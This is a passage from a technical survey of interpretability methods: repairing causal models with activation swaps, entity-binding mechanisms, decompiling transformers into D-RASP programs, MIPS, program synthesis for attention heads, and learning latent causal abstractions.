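1. Discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, so that a failed swap counts against the candidate and not against the network.
2. Run the alignment search for one variable and pick a site with a middling IIA.
3. Swap activations between every two inputs, in both directions. Call two inputs interchangeable if both outputs match the candidate's predictions.
4. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are interchangeable. Remove it and look for another.
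5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If a simple property of the input decides this, that property is probably the missing variable.

Nobody knows a fast way to find the largest such group exactly, so the researchers approximate it. They start from one of the ten best-connected inputs, keep adding whichever input leaves the highest share of interchangeable pairs in the group, and stop before that share falls below 98%. The 2020 study of BERT and the word "not" required every pair to be interchangeable, so a single failure could split a group.

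### The logic formula, starting from the answer

The search began with the candidate whose only variable is the final answer y, which scored about 0.78 at the site that holds only o3. With o4 standing for o1 AND o2, as in H1, a swap there gives:

network after the swap = (o4 of the base) OR (o3 of the source)

candidate's prediction = (o4 of the source) OR (o3 of the source)

These can differ only if the two inputs have different values of o4:

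| Two inputs (o1,o2,o3) | First into second: network / candidate | Second into first: network / candidate | Interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) | False / False | True / True | Yes |
| (1,1,0) and (0,0,0) | False / True | True / False | No |
| (1,1,1) and (0,0,0) | True / True | True / False | No |
| (1,1,1) and (0,0,1) | True / True | True / True | Yes |

Inputs with the same o4 are always interchangeable, and inputs with different o4 are interchangeable only if o3 is true in both. The largest group therefore consists of the inputs with o4 false, which make up three quarters of the total.

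The inputs of the real network split in the same way. Puyin and colleagues trained one classifier on the truth values of o1, o2 and o3, and another on features from a sparse autoencoder. The two classifiers largely agreed, so they added o4 to the candidate, which became y = o4 OR o3. The groups are also evidence against H2. If the network had run H2 and stored a at this site, the main group would not have included (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), the inputs for which H2's other variable b is false.

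The alignment search then found o4 almost perfectly at a late position and less cleanly at an earlier one. When the researchers grouped the inputs at the earlier position, o1 was false throughout the main group. They concluded that o4 splits into o1 and o2, which completes H1.

This last step takes some judgement. The earlier site holds o1. If it held nothing else, the cleanest split would be on o2, because the source's o1 is enough to give the source's o4 whenever both inputs have the same o2. The inputs with o1 false also form a group, since a swap among them changes nothing, and an approximate search could return either split. Both lead to the same repair here, but a person has to recognize that.

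### Where numbering entities breaks down

Entity binding is the task of keeping track of which things in a text belong together. A prompt might say "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and ask what Tim loves. Researchers have already repaired the candidate for this task several times by hand, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) traces the history. In the first version, the members of each pair shared a tag. In the next, the tag was an order number, like the numbers in the belief-tracking candidate of Prakash and colleagues.

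The best evidence for order numbers came from lists of two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried lists of up to 20 groups and compared three candidates, each with one variable:

- Positional: the network stores the number of the group that the question is about.
- Lexical: it stores the entity named in the question and looks up what goes with it.
- Reflexive: it stores a pointer to the answer itself and looks for that word in the list.

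The reflexive candidate makes sense for a question like "Who loves tea?" A transformer processes text from left to right, so at "Tim" it hasn't yet processed "tea" and can't label Tim with it. But it can store a pointer to Tim at "tea" and retrieve that pointer when the question mentions tea.

To separate the candidates, we can use the question about Tim as the base. The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

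| Variable replaced | Value from the source | Answer on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Group 2 | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Something with no influence | – | Tea |

In Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, position almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last of 20 groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the unexplained answers came from neighbouring groups, so position seems to give only a rough location there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for the rest. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical one when it came last.

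The swap in the table can't distinguish a pointer to "pie" from a finished answer, since both produce "pie". The researchers therefore changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the base. A finished answer would still produce "cod", but a pointer would find nothing in the base. The network didn't answer "cod" when they swapped at the layer they had been using, but it did when they swapped one layer later, after it had fetched the word.

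### Fitting the three mechanisms together

The combined model gives each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex[L] (only if i = L) + w_ref[R] (only if i = R)

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive variables point to. N is the normal curve centred on P, with a width σ that also depends on P. The other weights depend on L and R. The higher a group's score, the more likely the network is to choose that group's entity.

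To see how the mix works, suppose w_pos is 10 and w_lex is 3. In the middle of the list, with σ = 2, position adds 1.99 to its own group and 1.76 to each neighbour, so the lexical group scores highest with 3. Near the start, with σ = 0.5, position adds 7.98 to its own group, which then scores highest.

For a list of 20 groups, the model has 44 adjustable numbers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted them to the average results of swaps for the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R, holding out 30% of the combinations for validation and testing. The table shows how closely each version matched Gemma-2 2B's probabilities on sentences about performers, music and instruments. A score of 1 means identical probabilities.

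| Version | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical one | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive one | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All three, with position exact instead of spread out | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
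| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The older candidate, which uses only exact position, averaged 0.44. That is worse than the 0.50 from spreading the probability evenly, because the candidate puts all the probability on one group and is often wrong. Removing any of the three mechanisms makes the model worse in some cases, which justifies keeping all three.

The three mechanisms have also been found in other models, but their shares vary. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran such swaps on 22 models. Most transformers encode the order of tokens with a method called rotary encoding. Models that apply it the same way in every layer relied on position more than on either other mechanism. In models that vary or drop it in some layers, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. Position accounted for 65% of the classified answers in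 Qwen2.5 72B but only 22% in Gemma-4 2B. A researcher who reuses the combined model therefore has to refit its weights for each network.

The candidate may need further repair. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) suggests that tags for whole groups may not be enough for longer texts, where one person can have several relations, such as a birthplace and an employer. It proposes a grid with a cell for each pair of entity and relation.

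### What the groups reveal, and what they miss

Puyin and colleagues also applied their procedure to the positional candidate, using Gemma-2 2B and lists of ten groups. They sampled 512 prompts, which gives 261,632 swaps, and found that 24% of the pairs were interchangeable. The main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three entity groups or the last one. Selecting prompts by this position alone gave an IIA of 90%, and a classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features reached 98%.

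The procedure automatically found what Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by plotting results for each position. But "questions about the middle fail" describes the failure, not its mechanism, so a researcher would still have to think of the lexical and reflexive variables. In the logic task, the missing variable was a property of the input, so the classifier could find it. The gap between 90% and 98% suggests that something besides position affects whether a swap works, though a higher score doesn't show what.

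The third test is weaker evidence. Llama-3.1 8B completed sentences such as "People in Paris speak", and the researchers looked for a variable that holds the city's language. They used a version of the alignment search designed to change the language without changing the country, continent or time zone. The IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were interchangeable. The two clear groups were English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

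Puyin and colleagues conclude that the learned alignment separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. However, activations with no influence on the answer would also produce groups that follow single languages. If the base and source are both English-speaking cities, for example, the candidate predicts that the answer will stay "English", and swapping such activations would leave it unchanged. The group with o4 true in the logic task has the same weakness, since every answer in it is True. In that task, the evidence for o4 comes from the swaps that fail between groups. Requiring each group to include swaps that should change the answer, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2021, would help rule out such cases.

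### Giving different inputs different algorithms

A researcher can accept that several simple models each fit some inputs, instead of looking for one better model. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) studied a GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and at layer 11 only the total remained. In between, candidates such as "x + y has been computed" partly fitted, which could mean that at a given layer the network is further through the addition on some inputs than on others.

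A combined causal model assigns each input to one of the simple models and leaves the variables of the others empty. In the paper's illustration, the choice depends on x:

| Input (x,y,z) | Range of x | Intermediate variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,5,4) | Up to 3 | x + y = 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| (5,5,4) | 4 to 6 | y + z = 9 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| (8,5,4) | Above 6 | x + y + z = 17 | 17 |

The last row uses the trivial model, whose only variable is the answer and which can pass without explaining anything. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both faithfulness, which is the IIA, and strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength, while assigning every input to "x + y first" gives full strength but lower faithfulness.

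To balance the two, the researchers choose a minimum IIA. For each simple model, they collect as many inputs as they can while keeping IIA at or above that minimum, starting with the inputs that have the most successful swaps. They keep the largest collection, remove its inputs and repeat with the rest. Any inputs left at the end are assigned to the trivial model.

Another experiment used GPT-2 small, trained on 64 logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). A network could evaluate this expression from the inside out, or first rewrite it as X OR NOT Y. At layer 10, with a required IIA of 1.00, a combination of two causal models covered 88% of the inputs. One has a variable for the operator in front of X, and the other has a variable for the value of X after the rewrite. Each single model in that comparison covered less than half of the inputs. When the required IIA was 0.8, every model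 covered every input, so this threshold could not distinguish the candidates.

### When extra cases explain nothing

Adding simple models can only increase coverage, even if they are wrong. Suppose a wrong candidate has an independent 3/4 chance of predicting each swap correctly in a 64-input task. Then about 9/16 of the pairs are interchangeable, and the largest group with no failures will typically have nine or ten inputs. A second wrong candidate would add about nine more, so the two would cover close to 30% of the inputs with an IIA of 1.00. The 88% is far above that, but real failures aren't random, so the comparison is only rough.

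Pîslar and colleagues pick the inputs on which a model succeeds and then report its success on those same inputs. They also count only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model. If two models each covered half the inputs, half of all pairs would go untested. A fairer test would use some property of a new input to predict which model applies to it, and then run the swaps. Puyin and colleagues' classifier does the prediction step.

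A model that fits a restricted set of inputs can also misrepresent the computation. A LessWrong post about a small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability describes a system with two binary inputs. A simpler model is a valid abstraction of this system if the inputs are limited to (0,0) and (1,1), but it makes wrong predictions if (0,1) and (1,0) are also allowed.

It is therefore safest to treat a group as a clue. In the logic task, Puyin and colleagues made o4 a variable in a single model instead of keeping "answer o3 unless o4 is true" as a special case, and the alignment search then found it almost perfectly over all the inputs. The entity-binding model is closer to a list of cases because its weights change with position, but one formula covers every input, and the researchers tested it on combinations they hadn't used for fitting.

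Puyin and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a prior interpretation of the task, a limit that no test of this kind removes. They describe the method as closer to "a structured program search" than to a general solution. In the logic task, the search began with only the answer as a variable, but one classifier used labels for o1, o2 and o3 that the researchers had written when they designed the formula. Without those labels, the same two groups would have appeared, but someone would have had to examine lists of six tokens to work out what the inputs in each group had in common. The other classifier didn't need the labels, but a person still has to interpret its features. For the cities, the most heavily weighted features gave only weak hints of the languages, which were obvious from the cities themselves.

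The researchers also tested mostly single-variable candidates. They expect that when several variables interact, small errors will add up and large groups of inputs with a high IIA will be harder to find.

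## Extracting programs from trained networks

Repairing a candidate gets harder with every variable it needs, and a person still has to think of the variables. Some researchers instead take a trained network and rewrite it, mostly automatically, as a short program. Such a program is already close to a candidate model, because it consists of variables and rules for computing them. But it may produce the same outputs as the network in a different way, so we need to know how closely its variables correspond to anything inside the network.

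### A language shaped like a transformer

A Python program for finding the most common character in a text would probably use a loop. A transformer has no loops and works on all positions at once, in a fixed number of layers. In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav therefore proposed RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses a dialect called D-RASP.

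A D-RASP program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the number of that position. It computes everything else with four operations:

- Select gives each pair of positions a score, for instance a high one if they hold the same token.
- Aggregate turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. For each position, it then averages a variable over that position and all earlier ones. Together, select and aggregate do the work of an attention head.
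- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, like an MLP layer.
- Project turns a variable into a score for every possible next token.

In slightly simplified notation, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted for finding the most frequent character has three lines:

shares = aggregate(token), with equal weights

scores = project(shares), where each character's score is its share

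output = softmax(scores)

If the input is a start marker, the letters of "banana" and a separator, there are eight tokens. At the separator, the shares are 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n" and 1/8 for "b", so the program answers "a". The project step ignores the shares of the two markers.

### Rewriting the whole network

The method first rewrites the entire network as a very large program. This is possible because each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so each layer's input is a sum of separate contributions. The method gives each contribution its own variable and multiplies the relevant weights together into tables that a person can read. For example, one table lists how strongly each token attends to each other token, whether the network has 16 or 256 activations per position.

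In a network with four attention heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each variable is kept unchanged and also passes through each head, which makes five, and the MLP's response to each of these makes ten. The two starting variables therefore become 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. A head also needs a select line for every pair of variables it might compare, so the fourth layer, which starts with 2,000 variables, needs 4 × 2,000 × 2,000 = 16 million select lines. For the task of finding the most frequent character, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

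Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations before a component reads them, stands in the way of an exact translation. Leaving out some learned constants, it computes

(x − mean of the activations) ÷ (standard deviation of the activations)

The divisor depends on all the contributions, so the program can't follow one of them separately. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed number can replace the divisor without changing what the network does. They prove that if this assumption holds exactly, the program computes the same function as the network, and a linear calculation recovers the network's activations at every layer from the program's variables. They defend the assumption with evidence that language models lose little performance when researchers fine-tune them to use a fixed divisor.

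### Pruning and primitives

To shorten the program, the method attaches an adjustable gate to each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the value passing through it with a constant. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the outputs close to the original ones. It starts with large groups of lines and unfolds only those that survive, to avoid storing 16 million lines. At the same time, it learns the fixed numbers that replace the divisors in layer normalisation.

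The measure of success is match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program gives the same answer as the network at every position that counts. Huang and colleagues kept the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. The one-layer and four-layer networks trained to find the most frequent character both yielded the three-line program above.

The method then tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with primitives, which are basic operations such as "the same token", "one position earlier", "every third position" and "keep only the largest entry" from a library that the researchers wrote. Primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the element-wise operations in the published programs. For the others, a person has to study a heat map of the table or examples of the function's inputs and outputs.

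Average match accuracy was 95% both before and after this replacement, but it fell for some programs. One network had to answer three majority questions whose digits were interleaved, and its program's match accuracy fell from 92% to 80%.

### Copying, sorting and brackets

In the copying task, the network receives a string of distinct tokens, such as p q r, and has to repeat it after a separator. The extracted program uses only primitives. It begins by labelling each position with the token before it:

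| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Start | p | q | r | Separator | p |
| Label | – | Start | p | q | r | Separator |

To continue after the p at position 6, the program looks for an earlier position with the label p. It finds position 3, which holds q, so the next token is q. The same lookup gives r after q. After r there is nothing left to copy, so a constant that favours the end marker determines the output. Special rules for the markers make the copy begin with p.

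Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head, and theorists had already proposed it for this task. It would also add the step missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph, because the label explains why the model attends to "Sally".

The program for sorting repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the current one. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it outputs 4, 9, 10 and 15, then stops because no larger number exists. Its table of attention scores matched no primitive, but the heat map clearly shows that scores are highest for numbers slightly above the current one.

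Another program checks brackets that may be nested up to four deep, and it uses shares again:

opening bracket allowed if share of "(" − share of ")" < 4 × share of the start marker

A closing bracket is allowed if the share of "(" is larger than that of ")", and the string may end if the two are equal. After a start marker and "(()", the shares are 0.50 for "(", 0.25 for ")" and 0.25 for the start marker. Dividing the difference between the bracket shares by the start marker's share gives the depth, which is 1 here. This works at any length because the start marker appears exactly once, so its share shrinks at the same rate as the difference for a given depth. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse model also averages, but it compares the average with a fixed threshold, so it makes mistakes on long lists.

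Different networks often produced the same program. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts to identify the most frequent character, pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program because it doesn't specify which head does the averaging. For copying strings in which tokens can repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens cannot, they found two programs. One builds a combined variable for three tokens in an MLP layer, and the other uses only select and aggregate. A researcher who had extracted a program from only one of these networks might have assumed that the others used it too.

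### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Besides 11 algorithmic tasks, they used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. The table counts the tasks by whether the best network coped with the longer inputs:

| Kind of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled among these | Did not generalise | Decompiled among these |
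|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated tokens, deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even, and adding binary numbers.

The pattern fits an earlier theoretical conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks that didn't generalise rely on tangled heuristics, so there is no short program to find. They regard the failure to decompile these networks as "an interesting scientific insight about transformers", not a shortcoming of the method.

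The other explanation is that a network runs a simple algorithm that the method cannot express. This is plausible because the method failed to decompile the five networks trained on formal languages that scored 100% at every length tested. Layer normalisation was the obstacle in each case. One of these networks handled brackets nested up to three deep, though the method succeeded on networks for depths of two, four and twelve.

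Layer normalisation could be part of a simple algorithm. With only two activations, it maps both (5.1, 4.9) and (50, 40) to (1, −1). The output shows which number is larger, whatever their size, and no fixed multiplier could replace the division here. A network could use this for a comparison that D-RASP, which lacks the division, could reproduce only in a roundabout way. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program for this reason, but they think this is uncommon.

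However, one of the five languages supports their view. It contains the strings that end in a 0 followed only by 2s, and theory predicts that C-RASP, a closely related dialect, cannot express it. They suspect that the network had not fully learned the rule and that their test strings were too easy to reveal this.

Their additional experiments also weaken the link between generalising and having a short program. They trained ten networks on the interleaved majority questions from different random starts. None generalised, but the method decompiled two of them. This is unsurprising because a wrong shortcut can also be a short program.

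Success also depends on which inputs are used to compare the program with the network. Six networks were almost perfectly accurate on training lengths but did poorly on the longest inputs. When Huang and colleagues required the program to match the network only on training lengths, pruning worked for three of the six. The difficulty with these three had been reproducing the network's mistakes on longer inputs. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero, which is better evidence that the network's computation is tangled.

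### Recurrent networks as finite-state machines

An older method provides a clearer case of a language that lacks the right kind of variable. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which turns recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a list of activations, the hidden state, as its memory:

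new h = f(h, x), y = g(new h)

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly and simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then records the hidden states on many inputs. These often form tight clusters, so the network behaves like a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table of transitions between them.

MIPS next tries to interpret each cluster as a combination of bits or whole numbers. If the hidden state is a single number that only takes the values 0.5, 1.2 and 2.6, the gaps between them are all multiples of 0.7, so the values can stand for 0, 1 and 3. For bits, MIPS tries every way of assigning labels to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

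The final step is symbolic regression, a search for the simplest formula that reproduces a set of values. For adding two binary numbers digit by digit, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as an output digit and a carry. The table it had to explain depends only on how many ones there are among the old carry and the two new digits:

| Number of ones | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
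| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas set the output digit to 1 when there is an odd number of ones, and the carry to 1 when there is more than one. This is the school method of addition in binary, and MIPS found it without any example of an addition program. Michaud and colleagues then used a formal verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program, so the network might still fail on numbers longer than those in the tests.

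MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given one example input list with its output list and three attempts. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, though newer language models would probably do much better. The researchers also excluded every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn, so the benchmark shows how the two approaches can complement each other but not which is stronger.

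MIPS failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, and on finding the most common number in a list, even when the list contained only zeros and ones. Michaud and colleagues attribute the second failure to the network storing continuous quantities, whereas MIPS can only build programs from bits and whole numbers. D-RASP solves the zeros-and-ones version with the three-line program, because its variables include shares. The two methods were applied to different kinds of network, but a researcher with only MIPS might have concluded that the majority network runs no simple algorithm.

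MIPS also fails when the clusters are slightly noisy. A few wrong entries in the table prevent any simple formula from fitting all of it, although a person can often still see the rule.

### Symbolic regression on the outputs

Researchers also apply symbolic regression directly to the inputs and outputs of a network, to distil it into a formula. This can produce a useful summary, especially in the sciences, but it gives little information about the algorithm. Suppose a network computes (a + b)². The formulas

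(a + b)² and a² + 2ab + b²

fit its outputs equally well, though the first has a variable for the sum and the second has variables for three separate products. A search for the simplest formula would return the first even if the network computes the products. Fitting formulas to activations, as MIPS does, can distinguish the two.

The search for primitives in D-RASP is a recent version of the same idea. For each MLP function, the method tries the functions in its library and checks whether a linear calculation on their output can replace the MLP. Other groups make extraction easier by training modified transformers, for instance with discrete representations and attention weights. Huang and colleagues cite examples of this work from 2023 to 2026. The resulting programs describe the modified transformers and may not describe an ordinary one that has learned the same task.

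### Programs for attention heads

The networks so far were small, and each had learned a single task. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) study general language models but try to explain only the attention heads. For each head, they look for a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts how much each token attends to each earlier one.

Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote 1,664 programs, one for each attention head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, for about $150. It wrote each program from a summary of the head's strongest attention weights on simple stories, then had one chance to revise it after seeing where the program had done best and worst.

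The score for a program compares predicted and real attention weights:

overlap = (sum of the smaller weight in each pair) ÷ (sum of the larger weight in each pair)

If a token's actual attention weights on two tokens are 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 0.67. In the main results, the mean overlap for each head's best program is 0.69 in GPT-2, 0.74 in TinyLlama and 0.79 in Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower figures of 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. BERT, whose tokens can also attend to later ones, was harder to fit.

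In TinyLlama, the program that best fitted a head had been written for a different head in 99.9% of cases. When each program was tested on the head it was written for, the mean overlap was only 0.28. The language model's analysis of a head was therefore a poor guide to that head. Trying every program on every head worked better, probably because many heads follow a few generic patterns, such as attending mainly to the first token.

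Hayes and colleagues also replaced the attention weights of the best-fitting heads with the programs' predictions, because a good overlap doesn't show that a program captures anything the model needs. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Replacing 30 to 40% of the heads did little harm to the models' answers on six question-answering tests.

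However, deleting the same heads had nearly the same effect on those answers until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the heads that are easiest to fit seem to contribute little, so replacing them is an easy test to pass. Perplexity gives better evidence for the programs, because they raised it less than deletion did in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested.

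These programs suggest candidates for where information travels, for example that a head copies from the first token. They don't specify what the head copies, because the network still computes that. A program's variables may also have no counterpart in the network. For example, a program can use a grammar tool to find the subject of a sentence, while the head it imitates might rely on position.

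### Whether the variables match the inside

Each method ties its variables to the network in a different way, and the published tests compare different things:

| Method | Where its variables come from | What the published test compares |
|---|---|---|
| Decompiling to D-RASP | Paths through the network's own weights | The program's answers and the network's |
| MIPS | Clusters of hidden states | The program's answers and the correct ones |
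| Programs for attention heads | A language model's guess from attention patterns | Predicted and real attention, then performance with the prediction in place |
| Symbolic regression on outputs | The search for a formula | The formula's values and the network's |

MIPS only extracts programs from networks that solve the task perfectly, so a program that gives the correct answers also matches the network on the tested inputs. Its variables come from real hidden states, but they can be labelled in more than one way. The four clusters for binary addition could stand for the output digit and the carry, or for the output digit and whether it differs from the carry. Both labellings describe the states without error, and MIPS uses whichever makes the program shorter. The positions of the clusters could help a researcher choose between labellings. If the clusters form a parallelogram, each pair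 of parallel sides gives a direction that may hold one bit, and a researcher can test this by swapping activations along it. Michaud and colleagues found parallelograms in some networks, but in others the clusters looked random.

Decompiling to D-RASP ties the program most closely to the network, because each variable starts out as a particular path through the network. But pruning only shows that the paths it keeps are sufficient. Suppose two heads label each position with the previous token. Pruning may remove one of them, and the program will still correctly describe the network as computing this label. But in the original network, swapping the label in the head that was kept might change nothing, because the other head still supplies it. The program also describes a slightly altered network, with fixed numbers in place of the divisors and, in most programs, refitted MLPs.

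An interchange intervention on the original network would test the variables directly. For the copying program, take p q r, the separator and p as the base, which the network should continue with q. Take r p q, the separator and r as the source, which it should continue with p. The variable to swap is the label on the three tokens of the string:

| Token of the base string | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
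| Its own label | Start | p | q |
| Label from the source | Start | r | p |

After the swap, the label p belongs to the token r, so the program predicts that the network will continue with r. If the swapped activations had no influence, the network would still answer q, and if they held a finished answer, it would answer p. The decompiled program also specifies that the swap should be made at the output of the only attention head in the first layer. The test therefore needs no learned rotation, which removes the main source of the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues warn about.

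## Learning a high-level model from activations

Program extraction uses operations that researchers chose in advance, and the repair procedure starts from a candidate that somebody wrote. A more ambitious approach is to learn the high-level variables and the rules that connect them from measurements of the network alone. This would produce both a candidate model and an alignment, because each learned variable is a function of particular neurons.

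The idea predates its use on neural networks. Around 2016, Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed causal feature learning, which looks for large-scale causes and effects in detailed data. Suppose a researcher shows a mouse four patterns of lights. The mouse turns left on 20% of trials with pattern A or B, and on 90% with pattern C or D. Causal feature learning merges A with B and C with D because the patterns in each pair make a left turn equally likely. This gives a cause with two values, without the researcher having to guess what A and B have in common.

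Saulus and colleagues pursue the same aim using the modern definition of causal abstraction. Their high-level model must also predict the effects of interventions on the low-level system.

### Neurons that share parents and children

They assume that many neurons do similar jobs and therefore receive input from the same upstream neurons (their parents) and feed the same downstream neurons (their children). A few unmeasured latent variables can then connect the upstream neurons to the downstream ones. In a factor graph, neurons influence each other only through such latents.

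Take four upstream neurons a, b, c and d, four downstream neurons e, f, g and h, and two latents Z1 and Z2. The matrix Q lists which neurons feed which latent:

| Upstream neuron | Z1 | Z2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

The matrix Rᵀ lists which neurons each latent feeds:

| Latent | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

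The researcher sees neither of these. What the data can reveal is the matrix A, which records whether one neuron influences another:

| Upstream neuron | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three are related by

A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ

This is matrix multiplication, except that any total above 1 counts as 1. For example, neuron b reaches g through both latents, but its entry is still 1.

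The latents can be recovered from the minimal rows of A, which are the nonzero rows that don't contain a smaller nonzero row. The row for a is minimal, and so are the identical rows for c and d. The row for b isn't minimal because it contains both patterns. The two distinct minimal rows correspond to two latents, one feeding e, f and g and the other feeding g and h. The minimal columns, which are those for e, f and h, give the parents of each latent. The parents of the first latent are a and b (columns e and f), and the parents of the second are b, c and d (column h).

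This works because some neurons connect to only one latent. An in-anchor feeds a single latent, as a does, and an out-anchor receives input from a single latent, as e does. The anchor condition requires every latent to have at least one in-anchor and one out-anchor, but nobody needs to know in advance which neurons these are. Saulus and colleagues prove that only one factorisation satisfies the condition, up to renumbering the latents.

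Without anchors, one matrix can have several explanations. Here is an example that no factorisation with anchors can produce:

| Upstream neuron | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| t | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each upstream neuron may have its own latent that feeds two downstream neurons, or each downstream neuron may have its own latent that collects input from two upstream neurons. Both explanations use three latents and reproduce the matrix exactly, but they would give different candidate models.

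### Why the latents form a causal abstraction

To see what the latents can predict, give the first example some rules:

Z1 = a + b, Z2 = b + c + d

e = 2 × Z1, g = Z1 + Z2

Suppose that a third latent further downstream computes Z3 = e + g. Substituting the rules for e and g gives a model with only latents in it:

Z3 = 3 × Z1 + Z2

If a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 0 and 1, then Z1 and Z2 are both 3. The neurons e and g are both 6, so Z3 is 12, as it is in the latent model. Forcing e to 0 lowers Z3 to 6 in the network. In the latent model, the same intervention removes e's share from the rule for Z3, leaving Z3 = Z1 + Z2, which is also 6. Saulus and colleagues prove that the network and the latent model agree whichever neurons the researcher fixes, provided that the latents depend only on their parents.

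An interchange intervention would instead set the value of a latent. A researcher could change Z1 without changing Z2 by altering a and leaving b fixed, because b feeds both latents. In-anchors such as a are therefore also useful for testing.

The data don't determine a latent's scale. If Z1 were 10 × (a + b) and every neuron it feeds first divided it by 10, so that e = Z1 ÷ 5 and g = Z1 ÷ 10 + Z2, all the neurons would behave as before. If either the rules from neurons to latents or the rules from latents to neurons are linear, stretching and shifting a latent's values are the only changes that leave the neurons' behavior the same. If neither set is linear, any one-to-one relabelling of a latent's values fits equally well.

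### Recovering latents in simulations

The learning method, which builds on work by Lopez and colleagues from 2022, trains a model to predict the activations through a few latents. It also penalises loops, missing anchors and too many connections. Saulus and colleagues first tried it on simulated systems with 16, 64 or 128 variables and 3, 6 or 8 latents, so they could compare the learned latents with the true ones. They gave every system anchors.

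Over 13 settings in which at least one set of rules was linear, the mean correlation between learned and true latents was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. However, even badly scrambled latents score well on this measure. In six of these settings, mixing the true latents with a random rotation still gave 0.64 to 0.70, so the average result is roughly halfway between scrambled and perfect. The best setting, with 64 variables arranged in layers, scored 0.93 against 0.69 for the scrambled version. The worst, with 16 variables and no layers, scored only 0.73 against 0.68.

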